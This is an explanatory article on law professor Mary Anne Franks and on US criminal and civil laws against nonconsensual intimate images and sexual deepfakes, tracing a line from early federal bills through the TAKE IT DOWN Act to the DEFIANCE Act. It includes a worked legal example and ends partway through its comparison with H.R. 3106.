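# Mary Anne Franks, the DEFIANCE Act and the right to sue over sexual deepfakes

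## Franks, her organisation and the federal criminal bills

Mary Anne Franks is a law professor at George Washington University and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the sharing of intimate images without consent. Since 2013 she has drafted, advised on or criticised much of the American legislation on the subject, including the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue in federal court. But the federal bills she worked on longest were criminal ones, and her view of the DEFIANCE Act is hard to understand without them.

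Nonconsensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual images of an identifiable person shared without that person's consent. The images may be real, such as a photograph meant for a partner, a secret recording or a file stolen from a phone, or they may be fake. A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image or video of a real person, now usually made with AI. Franks (2024), in *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, traced the word "deepfake" to a Reddit user who put famous women's faces into pornographic videos in 2017. She told Congress that by 2024 a single photograph of an ordinary person was enough to make a convincing fake.

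Newspapers long used the term "revenge porn" for real intimate images shared without consent. In UVA Law's *History of CCRI*, a conversation recorded for the organisation's tenth anniversary, Franks said she dislikes the phrase because "revenge" implies that the victim did something to deserve it and assumes a personal grudge that many people who share such images do not have.

Legislatures can respond to this conduct with a criminal ban, a right to sue, or both. Under a criminal ban, the state investigates and prosecutes the offender, who may go to prison. The victim does not have to pay a lawyer, but she has little control over the case, since a prosecutor can decline it. A right to sue, which lawyers call a civil cause of action, lets the victim bring the case herself. If she wins, she gets money or a court order, such as one to delete the images, but the offender does not go to prison.

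The choice also affects websites. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from most civil suits and state prosecutions over what their users post, but not from federal criminal cases. Franks pointed out in her testimony that platforms cannot use Section 230 as a defence against a federal criminal charge, so technology companies had good reason to care how Congress worded any new federal crime.

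### Holly Jacobs and the model statutes

CCRI grew out of the case of Holly Jacobs, who was finishing a doctorate in psychology in Miami when she received an email giving her 22 minutes to reply before "the distribution" began. She knew at once that it came from a former boyfriend. Three days later, according to Franks's *Drafting an Effective "Revenge Porn" Law* (2021), her intimate photographs were on more than 200 websites, and her boss and a co-worker had received copies. Jacobs spent a month sending takedown notices at night until the pictures were gone, but within two weeks they were on 300 sites. Lawyers and police officers repeatedly told her that her ex had broken no law, and she eventually changed her name.

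In 2012 Jacobs read an article on online abuse by Franks, who then taught at the University of Miami, and went to see her. She asked whether this was really legal, and Franks told her that in most places it was. Jacobs asked for help in changing the law. Franks put her in touch with Danielle Citron, another law professor, and the three of them formed CCRI with the activist Charlotte Laws.

Franks had never written a statute before 2013, when she posted a model one on a legal blog. She recalled to UVA Law that readers told her it would destroy free speech and that she was protecting women who had made bad choices. She refined the text and kept the central idea. Citron remembers it as a model state law. *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”* (Williams, 2025) also quotes a post in which Franks wrote that she first drafted a model federal statute in 2013. It is unclear how much the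 two texts differed.

Before CCRI existed, only New Jersey, Alaska and Texas had criminal laws that covered the conduct. By October 2021, 48 states had one, and by May 2025 every state but South Carolina did. CCRI advised drafters in most of them, though Franks concedes that the final laws do not always follow its recommendations. Definitions and penalties vary widely between states, which is one reason she wants a federal crime as well.

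### The Intimate Privacy Protection Act

Franks began working on a federal criminal bill in 2013 with the office of Jackie Speier, a California Democrat in the House. Speier introduced it on 14 July 2016 as the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, with two Democratic and two Republican cosponsors.

The wording appears in a discussion draft dated five weeks earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intimate Privacy Protection Act of 2016* (2016). A prosecutor would have had to prove that the defendant knowingly distributed an image by mail, over the internet or through another channel of interstate commerce. The image had to show sexually explicit conduct, naked genitals or a post-pubescent female nipple, and the person in it had to be identifiable from the image or from information displayed with it. The defendant also had to have acted "with reckless disregard for the person's lack of consent".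 The maximum penalty would have been five years in prison.

Franks takes her definition of reckless disregard from the Model Penal Code, a template that many states follow. Under that definition, the offender must have known of a substantial risk that the person had not consented, and gone ahead without justification. It was not enough that the offender ought to have known of the risk, which would be negligence. The prosecutor did not have to show that the defendant wanted to harass or humiliate anyone. The draft made exceptions for law enforcement, for people reporting unlawful activity, for voluntary exposure in public or in lawful commercial settings, and for disclosures "in the bona fide public interest".

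It also exempted platforms from liability for what their users posted, unless a platform intentionally promoted or solicited material it knew violated the law. VICE compared the introduced bill with a much stricter draft that had circulated in May 2015. Under that draft, search engines, website operators and app developers would have faced liability unless they removed or delisted an image within 48 hours of notice. The draft called this a "safe harbor", but Section 230 already protected the companies from most such claims, so the removal requirement would in practice have been a new duty.

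VICE thought it likely that the technology companies had got that duty removed. Its sources said that Google had taken part in the drafting, and Speier publicly thanked Facebook and Twitter for their support. Her office described Google as "neutral" and would not answer questions about who was responsible for the deletion. The companies' involvement is therefore fairly well attested, but their responsibility for the deletion is inferred from how the bill changed. The exemption was worth having in any case, because Section 230 would not have protected a platform against a federal criminal charge and the bill now largely did. Eric Goldman, a law professor who specialises in Section 230, was unsure whether the clause changed existing law at all.

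Free-speech critics worried more about ordinary users than about platforms. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already won a permanent halt to the enforcement of Arizona's law in 2015. In BuzzFeed News' *Congress Wants To Criminalize Revenge Porn*, ACLU staff attorney Lee Rowland argued that a federal law should reach only people who "maliciously and intentionally invade another person's privacy". Otherwise, she said, it could catch anyone who shared nudity without permission. Techdirt's *Federal Revenge Porn Bill Not As Bad As It Could Have Been* fairly criticised the bill's drafting, using the example of the singer Lenny Kravitz, who accidentally exposed himself on stage in 2015. A great many people shared the video, and it was unclear whether they would all have risked five years in prison under the bill. The exception for voluntary exposure would not have helped them, because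 the exposure was an accident. Their liability would have depended on the meaning of "public interest", which the bill left undefined.

An intent requirement would have dealt with the Kravitz case, but Franks thinks its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. In her 2021 guide for legislators, she argues that it confuses a defendant's state of mind with his motive. Criminal liability normally depends on whether he knew what he was doing, and seldom on why he did it. Motives also vary, and she cites California Highway Patrol officers who, as a "game", forwarded pictures from the phones of women they had arrested, and care workers who posted explicit images of patients for entertainment. Neither group wanted the victims to find out, let alone suffer.

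Franks adds that nearly 80% of perpetrators in CCRI's own study gave some motive other than hurting the victim. That figure deserves some caution because people do not readily admit to malice, and the sample was small. Of the 3,044 adult social media users surveyed, one in twenty admitted to sharing such images, so the figure rests on roughly 150 people's accounts of their own motives. The individual cases are better evidence. In response to this kind of argument, Techdirt said that any court would treat running a revenge porn site for money as a form of malice. That may be right, but it is hard to see how the same reasoning would cover the highway patrol officers.

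Franks has the stronger constitutional argument. She notes that the US Supreme Court has never required a motive element in laws on expression, and that courts in North Carolina and New York struck down cyberbullying laws whose references to tormenting or harassing people were too vague. By 2021 every state supreme court to consider a law against nonconsensual intimate imagery had upheld it. The 2019 Illinois ruling is the strongest support for her position because the state's statute, based on CCRI's model, didn't require intent to harass. It also covers people who *should* have known that consent was missing, a lower bar than the federal bill set. The US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2020. This record weakens the claim that Speier's bill needed a malice requirement to survive a constitutional challenge, though it doesn't prove that the bill would have survived.

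### From the SHIELD Act to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The 2016 bill did not pass. Speier and John Katko, a Republican from New York, reintroduced it in May 2019, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, was preparing a companion bill. EPIC's *Intimate Privacy Protection Act Reintroduced in Congress* (2019) still used the old name, but the measure became known as the SHIELD (Stopping Harmful Image Exploitation and Limiting Distribution) Act.

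The basic offence was still disclosing a private, authentic intimate image without the consent of the person shown, so it did not cover fakes. Like its predecessor, SHIELD was a criminal bill, which federal prosecutors would have enforced and which gave victims no right to sue. The House passed it in 2021 as part of the Violence Against Women Reauthorization Act, but the criminal provision did not become law. Congress instead enacted a civil remedy for real images in 2022. The Senate passed SHIELD in July 2024, and the following year it became part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

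Franks says that she drafted the 2013 model statute and worked with Speier's office on the first federal bill, and that CCRI "assisted in drafting" SHIELD. BuzzFeed News likewise reported in 2016 that she had "helped shape" the efforts in Congress. The Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's two lead Senate sponsors, gives a different history. It names the ENOUGH Act, a 2017 Senate bill that Klobuchar introduced with Harris and the Republican Richard Burr, as the first version, and it mentions neither Franks nor Speier's bill from the year before. Politicians' press releases tend to focus on the politician's own role, so the omission is weak evidence against Franks. Still, the accounts support describing her only as the author of a model statute and a contributor to the bills.

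The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate unanimously in February 2025 and the House by 409 votes to 2 in April. President Trump signed it on 19 May. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of a person without consent, including forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic images. The maximum sentence is two years where the victim is an adult and three where the victim is a minor, well below the five years proposed in 2016. The act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, an idea that Speier's bill had dropped. This time several of the large technology companies supported it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule.

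Franks called the result "bittersweet". In the post that Williams quotes, she was gratified that the Act used much of the language from her 2013 model and much of her later language on sexual forgeries, but she called the takedown rule a "poison pill". In DiResta, Franks and colleagues' *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (2025), a podcast discussion from the legal publication Lawfare, she said the criminal provisions were better than most state laws but had one "terrible loophole". The Act exempts anyone who publishes an image in which they appear. The sponsors presumably meant to protect people who post pictures of themselves. As Franks reads it, the exemption also covers a man who posts a video of himself having sex with a former partner, which is a very typical case. CCRI raised the problem repeatedly, but the sponsors kept the exemption.

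Franks argues that the takedown half of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has almost none of the careful definitions and exceptions in the criminal half, so a request can reach lawful material. The Act also creates no liability for knowingly false statements in a removal request, unlike the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 copyright law with a similar system. She expects a "torrent" of bad-faith complaints that will delay the real ones. She also suspected that the takedown rule missed deepfakes, because it borrows a term from an existing civil statute that refers to authentic images. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) later described the rule as covering images "real or fake", but a platform fighting a penalty over a deepfake could still try her argument in court.

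The other guests shared many of these worries, but not all of them reached her conclusion. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, told DiResta and colleagues that the rule would clearly help get some images removed, and that many victims do not want to go to court and just want the pictures gone. This is the best argument for the rule. Franks predicts in response that the process will not work well and that Congress will have given victims false hope. She would rather see Section 230 reformed.

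### Enforcement up to late 2026

In April 2026, James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Prosecutors believed he was the first person in the country to be convicted under it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and had sent fabricated pornographic videos of one of them to her co-workers. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries, the only one of the three offences that falls under the Act.

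In September a court sentenced him to 15 years. Most of that term must come from the other charges, because the new Act, which the headlines credited, allows a maximum of two or three years for publication. The Act was also in force for only the last few weeks of his campaign. Cole (2026) notes in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Ohio had no law of its own aimed at deepfakes, so the Act did fill a gap.

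Federal authorities have also seized websites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported one such seizure in June. On 7 October prosecutors in Virginia announced the seizure of two domains that sold hacked intimate images of women and girls, some of them children, while French police arrested the suspected administrator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) does not name the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the October case is better evidence of federal interest in the problem than of the new law being used.

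The takedown rule took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the signing. According to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), it applies to sites, services and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' own content. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. It also wrote to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC told them that they appeared to have no process for removal requests and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

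In late September the FTC was still explaining to the public how to report a platform (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act by late 2026. In 2025 Franks had said she feared that the agency would use the rule against the administration's enemies, and that it would lack the money and staff to do much at all. In CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, experts raised similar doubts about its resources and priorities just before enforcement began. So far the record fits the second fear better than the first, though half a year is a short time for a regulator to build a case.

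## The right to sue over real images: the 2018 uniform act and the 2022 federal law

While the federal criminal bills were stalled in Congress, Franks also helped write a civil law for the states. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are appointed by state governments to draft model statutes, approved it in July 2018. The *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act* (2018) names Franks as reporter, the expert who prepares the text for the drafting committee, which had ten commissioners. It is her best-documented work on the right to sue. The commissioners may have overruled her on particular points, but CCRI publishes the act on its own website.

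At the end of 2018, more than 40 states had made the conduct a crime, but only a dozen or so gave victims a specific right to sue. In its prefatory note, the Commission acknowledges that criminal law can deter offenders and express society's condemnation but considers civil law "better suited to compensate victims".

Victims could already bring claims such as defamation, but the Commission thought these were often insufficient. Copyright belongs to whoever took the picture, so it may help with a selfie but not with a photograph taken by a partner or a hidden camera. Privacy law differs between states, which leaves victims unsure of their rights when images cross state lines. Negligence claims usually require physical harm. Claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress often fail because the standard, "extreme outrageous conduct", is so vague.

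### How the uniform act works

A person can sue under the act if someone intentionally disclosed, or threatened to disclose, a private intimate image of her without her consent, and this harmed her. She must be identifiable from the image or from details displayed with it. Emotional distress counts as harm even if she lost no money. Consent has to be "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary", so silence is not enough. Agreeing to be photographed, or sending a picture to a partner, is not by itself consent to wider sharing.

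An image is private if the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained it, or if someone got it by theft, fraud, voyeurism or similar means. This covers a topless selfie sent to a partner in confidence but not a picture from a public nude beach. The act also protects people exposed against their will in public, such as a woman who loses her clothes in a car accident. It would probably also cover Lenny Kravitz's accident on stage, which Techdirt cited in arguing against the 2016 criminal bill. People who shared that video could argue that it was a matter of public concern, but under the act his fame alone would not make it one.

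The Commission left states a choice about the defendant's state of mind. Under the narrower version, he must have known that the person had not consented, that the image was private and that she was identifiable. Under the broader version, reckless disregard of those facts is enough. The Commission takes its definition of recklessness from a 1968 Supreme Court defamation case, so the defendant must have disclosed the image despite serious doubts. Suppose a man finds a stranger's nude photographs in a group chat and forwards them. Under the narrower version, he is not liable unless he knew that she had not consented, but under the broader one he could be liable if he seriously doubted that she had.

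A defendant can avoid liability by proving that he disclosed the image in good faith to the police, in a legal proceeding, for medical purposes or to report misconduct. An employee who receives a picture from a harassing boss can therefore forward it to the personnel department. The act also exempts disclosures meant to help the person shown and those related to "a matter of public concern or public interest". The Commission included the last exception to comply with the First Amendment. It admits that the line between public and private concern is not "crystal clear", so courts would have to draw it case by case.

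A winning plaintiff can recover her actual losses or statutory damages, whichever is greater. The act's suggested ceiling on statutory damages is $10,000 for each defendant, however many times he shared the image. The Commission hoped that statutory damages would spare victims from testifying about their suffering "in invasive detail", but a plaintiff still has to prove that she suffered some harm. She can also claim the defendant's profits and punitive damages, and the court may order him to stop and to pay her lawyer's fees. Depending on the state's existing rules, she can sue under a pseudonym or ask the court to remove identifying details from its papers. The suggested time limit for suing is four years from when she discovered the disclosure, or should have, or four years from the date of the threat if she is suing over one.

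None of this gives her much of a claim against a website. The uniform act requires courts to read it consistently with Section 230, which a state law could not override anyway. The realistic defendant is therefore the person who posted the image.

### The privacy argument and fabricated images

The Commission defends the act against First Amendment challenges by treating it as a privacy law. American law already restricts the disclosure of medical records, student records, genetic data and even video rental histories, sometimes with criminal penalties and often for mere negligence. The Supreme Court has never suggested that privacy laws as such violate the First Amendment. The Commission argues that if a state can protect the list of films someone has rented, it can also protect her nude photographs. It concludes that even the reckless-disregard version is constitutional, but warns states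 that this version is more likely to be challenged and that a state that lost might have to pay the challengers' costs.

The analogy is good but incomplete, because most of those laws bind organisations that hold records about their customers, patients or students, while the uniform act applies to anyone, including a stranger the victim never trusted with anything.

The state supreme courts that upheld such laws reached the same conclusion, but most held the laws to a higher standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) reviewed rulings from five states. The courts in Indiana, Minnesota, Texas and Vermont applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test, because the laws restricted, or might have restricted, speech on the basis of its content; the Illinois court did not. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but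 these did because the courts considered privacy a compelling reason for them and found them narrow enough.

The same argument works badly for fabricated images, because a deepfake does not disclose a real private image of anyone. The Commission's comment on the term "intimate image" limits it to "an actual visual representation of an individual", such as a photograph or video. The comment excludes paintings, drawings and other figurative representations, and describes the harm they cause as "of a different nature" from a breach of privacy. It does not mention deepfakes, and a lawyer could argue that a photorealistic video is closer to a photograph than to a painting. But the plaintiff would also have to show that the image was private, and a fake that a stranger made on his own computer from a public profile picture would hardly qualify.

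For figurative representations, the Commission relies on older claims, including defamation, misappropriation of a person's image and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Yet it describes two of these, defamation and emotional distress, as "often insufficient" for real images. Defamation may work slightly better for a fake because it requires a falsehood, but the claim could still fail if the maker openly labels the image as fake.

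At least nine states appear to have adopted the uniform act. According to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SHB 1165* (2023), a representative of the Commission testified that seven states and Guam had already done so. Washington then passed it with no votes against. The act replaced the state's existing civil law on the subject, adding a right to sue over threats and the option of statutory damages. Washington chose the broader reckless-disregard standard.

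The Utah Legislature's *Uniform Intimate Images Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, requires actual knowledge and keeps the $10,000 ceiling. Utah also added an exemption for internet providers, search engines and cloud services that did not create the image. Neither state extended the definition to fabricated images when it adopted the act. The omission is more surprising in Utah, because sexual deepfakes had been a well-known problem for years by then. However, the act leaves any other state remedies in place.

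### The 2022 federal right to sue

Congress created a federal right to sue in section 1309 of the Violence Against Women Act reauthorisation, which became law on 15 March 2022 and took effect that October. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a person can sue anyone who disclosed an intimate image of her without her consent, if he knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. The disclosure must also involve interstate or foreign commerce, or a means of it such as the internet. A guardian, relative or other suitable person can take over the claim of a child, an incapacitated person or someone who has died.

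The plaintiff can recover either her actual damages or a fixed $150,000 in liquidated damages, which is 15 times the uniform act's suggested ceiling. She can also recover her legal costs in either case. She can seek the fixed sum without proving harm, because harm is not an element of the claim. The court can also order the defendant to stop showing the image and protect the identity of a plaintiff who uses a pseudonym.

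In other respects the federal law is narrower. It does not cover threats, and it does not mention punitive damages or the defendant's profits. Its exceptions are much the same as those in the uniform act, but it adds one for commercial pornography, unless the producer used force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion.

The federal law also shares some of the uniform act's wording. Both define consent as "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary" authorisation and except a disclosure "reasonably intended to assist" the person shown. This language and the $150,000 figure were already in the U.S. Senate's *Intimate Imagery and Privacy Protection Act of 2020*, which Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced that December with the Republicans Josh Hawley and Thom Tillis. The resemblance is fairly strong evidence that the uniform act, and so Franks's work on it, influenced the federal civil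 law, but it does not show that she worked on Hassan's bill.

In March 2021 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a version of the reauthorisation that would have created both a civil action and a crime. Section 1412 reproduced Hassan's right to sue almost word for word. Section 1413 was the SHIELD Act, which also covered threats and set a maximum of two years in prison for each victim.

Congress kept the right to sue but not the criminal provision. The contents list of the *Violence Against Women Act Reauthorization Act of 2022* (2022) includes the right to sue as section 1309 but has no SHIELD Act section. *Congress Reauthorizes the Violence Against Women Act, Adds More Protections*, a commentary on the law, notes that it supported state, tribal and local efforts to prosecute the sharing of intimate images. Congress was therefore helping other governments prosecute this conduct before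 it had made it a federal crime.

Congress dropped the half that CCRI had helped to draft. In her March 2024 testimony, Franks told Congress that it had "not yet prohibited" the disclosure of real intimate images and asked it to "finally pass" SHIELD. Section 1309's right to sue had been in force for almost a year and a half by then, so she evidently did not count it as a prohibition.

### Suits under the federal law

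It is unclear how many people have sued under section 1309, but some have won. In *Aaron v. Ferrell*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the plaintiff had sent a private video of herself to a man who was also involved with the defendant, Ferrell. He testified that he woke up one morning in October 2022 to find Ferrell looking through his phone. A few days later the video appeared in a Facebook group chat.

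Ferrell denied sharing it, and the friend who saw it there had kept no screenshots. The man was also a flawed witness, since he had a fraud conviction and had married Aaron by the time of the trial. The judge still found his account more credible than that of Ferrell, who admitted posting about going through "his" phone and finding videos of other women.

Ferrell also argued that Aaron had sent the video without limiting its use. The judge refused to infer consent from silence, because that would make the law "largely unenforceable". It also did not matter that Aaron had posted other sexual pictures of herself. She disclaimed actual damages, and the only damages she sought were the fixed $150,000. The July 2025 opinion grants her judgment but does not state an amount.

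The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama cited two earlier decisions. In *Doe v. Sultan* (2023), a federal court in North Carolina found that an intimate video posted on Facebook violated section 1309. In *K.I. v. Tyagi* (2024), a federal court in Maryland treated WhatsApp as a means of interstate commerce. The judge in Aaron's case likewise rejected the argument that a message sent and received within one city fell outside the law.

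These rulings also bear on whether section 1309 is constitutional. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier right to sue under the Violence Against Women Act, partly because the violence it covered was not economic activity. *Congress Reauthorizes the Violence Against Women Act, Adds More Protections* raises the possibility of a similar challenge to section 1309. The new section looks safer because every plaintiff must prove a link to interstate commerce, which the older provision did not require.

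The Congressional Research Service pointed out that section 1309 shares important features with the state laws that survived free speech challenges, including a mental-state requirement and an exception for matters of public concern. Unlike the Minnesota, Texas and Vermont laws, however, it does not expressly require that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

The most famous award for this kind of abuse came under state law. Eghbal (2025) recounts in *The Price of Inaction* that a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion, including $1 billion in punitive damages, to a woman known as D.L., whose former partner had posted her images on a pornographic website and sent them to her family and co-workers.

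The former congresswoman Katie Hill sued her ex-husband, the Daily Mail and the website RedState under state law over intimate images of her, but the judge dismissed her claims on First Amendment grounds and ordered her to pay about $220,000 in the defendants' legal fees. Her case might also have failed under Section 1309, because a newspaper could invoke the section's public-concern exception.

Platforms are even harder to sue. Section 1309 does not specify how it interacts with Section 230, and the Congressional Research Service thought a court would probably apply both laws. A platform would then be liable only for images it had helped to create or develop. Eghbal proposes amending the law so that a platform that knows about an image and fails to remove it counts as having distributed it.

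Section 230 also protects *users* who pass on other people's content. Many intimate images are selfies that the defendant did not create, so even a former partner who posted one might in theory try this defence, though it does not come up in *Aaron v. Ferrell*.

No court appears to have settled whether section 1309 covers altered images. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana read "intimate visual depiction" as any photo, video or other visual image with the required content. That reading is broad enough to include a fake as a type of image, but the fake would still need the required content. The law also allows a person to be identifiable by her "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic". A woman whose face someone had put on another body could rely on that wording, but the defendant would reply that the naked body was not hers.

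Franks evidently takes the narrower view, since she told Congress that the DEFIANCE Act would "expand" the existing civil law to inauthentic material. The Senate text of the bill adds digital forgeries to section 1309, which suggests that its drafters did not want to rely on the existing wording either.

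## The DEFIANCE Act: its terms, its authorship and its progress

The DEFIANCE Act followed a scandal over sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift. In January 2024, users of the message board 4chan and the messaging service Telegram made the images with tools that included Microsoft's image generator. The pictures then went viral on X, formerly Twitter, as Franks told Congress that March. On 30 January, the Democratic senators Dick Durbin and Amy Klobuchar and the Republican senators Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley introduced the bill, in full the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act, which would add fabricated images to the 2022 law.

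Durbin and Graham (2024), in *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, cited the Swift images as an example of how people use deepfakes to exploit and harass women, particularly famous ones. The scandal probably affected the bill's timing more than its contents. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *Tell Congress to pass The DEFIANCE Act* lists 60 organisations as having signed in support when the bill was introduced, and that many signatures would be very hard to collect in a few days. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on 7 March with cosponsors from both parties.

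### What the bill covers

The current text is U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed in January 2026. It calls a sexual deepfake an "intimate digital forgery" and sets three conditions for an image to count as one. Someone must have made the image with software or other technology, which includes altering a real photograph. It must falsely represent the person depicted, the nudity or the sexual conduct. And a reasonable person viewing it as a whole must be unable to tell it from an authentic picture of the person depicted.

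The second condition makes it hard for a defendant to argue that the naked body under the woman's face was not hers, an argument that might work under the 2022 law. The third excludes cartoons, paintings and crude composites. An image with an extra finger in the background might still meet the definition, since the test is how the whole image looks, but courts would have to decide how bad a fake must be to fall outside it.

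An image that meets the three conditions is a forgery even if a caption, or the site where it appears, makes clear that it is fake. Franks had recommended such a rule in her 2024 testimony. She pointed out that visitors to one notorious site, MrDeepFakes, could tell from its name what they were looking at, and that people shown in deepfakes feel exposed and humiliated whether or not anyone is fooled. Captions also tend to get lost as an image spreads. She added that people who see false information repeatedly may come to remember it as true, even when someone showed it to them to correct it.

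Her point about humiliation is the strongest, but it fits poorly with the usual legal reason for punishing fakes. Courts have long allowed laws against fraud, defamation and forgery because these deceive people, and a clearly labelled deepfake may deceive nobody. Franks answers that the law already restricts some false images and statements whether or not people are likely to believe them. Her examples are the civil claim of false light, for portraying someone in a misleading and offensive way, and the federal ban on child pornography that puts real children's faces on adult bodies. Even so, a First Amendment challenge to the bill might well start with the labels clause.

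The bill would let the person shown sue anyone who knowingly:

- disclosed the forgery;
- solicited and received it;
- produced or possessed it with intent to disclose it; or
- produced it without any such intent, subject to an extra condition.

In each case she must not have consented, and the defendant must have known this or recklessly disregarded it. A defendant who made the image without intending to share it is liable only if he also knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it harmed her or was reasonably likely to.

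The January 2024 version was looser. According to Durbin and Graham's summary, it covered anyone who "received" a forgery while knowing of or recklessly disregarding the lack of consent. The later version also requires that the recipient solicited the forgery, which protects people who open a message without knowing what is in it. The summary also mentions no requirement of likely harm for people who only made an image. It defined a digital forgery as an image made to "falsely appear to be authentic", without the reasonable-person test.

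The exceptions in the 2022 law, including the one for matters of public concern, would apply to forgeries too. As with real images, consent to making a forgery would not by itself be consent to sharing it.

A winning plaintiff can take either a fixed sum or her actual damages. The fixed sum, or liquidated damages, is $150,000, as it is now for real images. It rises to $250,000 if the defendant acted in relation to an actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of her, or if his actions directly led someone else to do one of these things. Actual damages include the defendant's profits. She has to prove only his gross revenue, and he then has to prove his expenses, which would make it easier to sue someone who sells deepfakes to order. She can recover her legal fees in either case, and the court can award punitive damages and order him to delete the image.

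The bill would give a victim ten years to sue from the day she reasonably discovers the violation or the day she turns 18, whichever is later. Durbin and Graham say this is more than double the default limit. The court could let her use a pseudonym and order the parties to black out or seal identifying details. It could also keep the images in its own custody while the lawyers exchange evidence, so that fewer people see them.

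Much of this would also help victims of real images, because the bill rewrites the remedies for all of section 1309. A plaintiff like Aaron in the Alabama case could ask for punitive damages as well as the fixed sum.

### A worked example

Suppose the bill is law and Mark copies a photograph of his colleague Anna from their employer's website. He runs it through a nudify app and posts the result in a group chat with eight co-workers, captioned "AI, obviously".

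Anna can sue Mark in federal court. Her face makes her identifiable and the app generated the nudity, so if the picture looks real, it is a forgery, whatever the caption says. She must prove that he knowingly made or shared it, that she did not consent, and that he knew or recklessly disregarded that she did not consent. He will struggle to dispute the last point because he never asked her. She must also show a link to interstate commerce, as under the 2022 law, but the app and the group chat should be enough. She does not have to prove that the picture harmed her.

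Anna may also have claims against some of the others. Ben solicited and received the picture, because he had asked Mark to make it. Carl forwarded it to a friend, which is disclosure. Dave saved it and planned to post it later, which is possession with intent to disclose, though Anna would need evidence of his plan. The other five only looked at it, and she could not sue them even if they had kept copies for themselves.

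Carl might say that he ignored the caption and thought the picture was real. He is liable only if he "knowingly disclosed the intimate digital forgery", and the bill does not specify whether he had to know that it was a forgery. It would be strange if this mistake excused him, because forwarding a real picture without consent is also grounds for a suit, but a court would have to decide.

Anna could recover $150,000 and her legal fees from Mark. She could claim $250,000 if the picture was part of a campaign of harassment. The bill does not define harassment, so her lawyer might argue that posting the picture among her co-workers was harassment in itself. If she lost her job and could prove a loss larger than either sum, she would do better to claim actual damages. It is unclear whether she could collect the fixed sum only once or separately from Mark, Ben, Carl and Dave.

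If Mark had made the picture for himself and never meant to share it, Anna would have a much weaker case. She would have to find out that the picture existed, and then show that he knew or recklessly disregarded that merely making it was likely to harm her.

Her chances against the companies are harder to judge. She could argue that the app's maker "produced" the forgery, but she would have to prove that it did so knowingly and that it knew of or recklessly disregarded her lack of consent. She might be able to prove this if the app was sold for digitally undressing strangers. The chat service could probably still rely on Section 230, because the bill does not amend that law and is not meant to limit other federal laws.

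### Who wrote it

Nothing in the public record shows that Franks wrote the DEFIANCE Act. The best-documented claim belongs to the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an advocacy group founded by Omny Miranda Martone, which says it "worked with victims and Congress to draft" the bill. The group has an interest in playing up its role, but Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the bill's lead House sponsor, supports the claim. At a press conference in January 2026, she described Martone as "essential in crafting and advocating for this legislation" (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates*, 2026). Neither account specifies who wrote which clauses.

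Franks claimed much less in her testimony. She said that the bill "adopts the term 'digital forgery,'" which CCRI had suggested in 2019. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, from the NNEDV, a national network of domestic violence organisations, also attributes the term to CCRI, though not its use in this bill. In the same testimony, Franks said that CCRI had "assisted in drafting" the SHIELD Act and had "worked on" another deepfake bill with its sponsor. Since she mentioned CCRI's work on those bills, her silence about any role in drafting DEFIANCE is fairly good evidence that she had none, at least in the 2024 version.

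Franks may have influenced the bill indirectly. It amends a law whose definition of consent matches the one in the uniform act she helped write, and adds only the word "competent" to that definition. The labels clause also matches her advice, but the resemblance does not make her a drafter, and others could have reached the same conclusion about labels on their own.

### Franks's comparison with H.R. 3106

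The other deepfake bill was H.R. 3106, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which CCRI worked on with Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat. In March 2024 Franks called it the "strongest and most effective bill proposed by Congress so far" because it combined a criminal offense with a right to sue.

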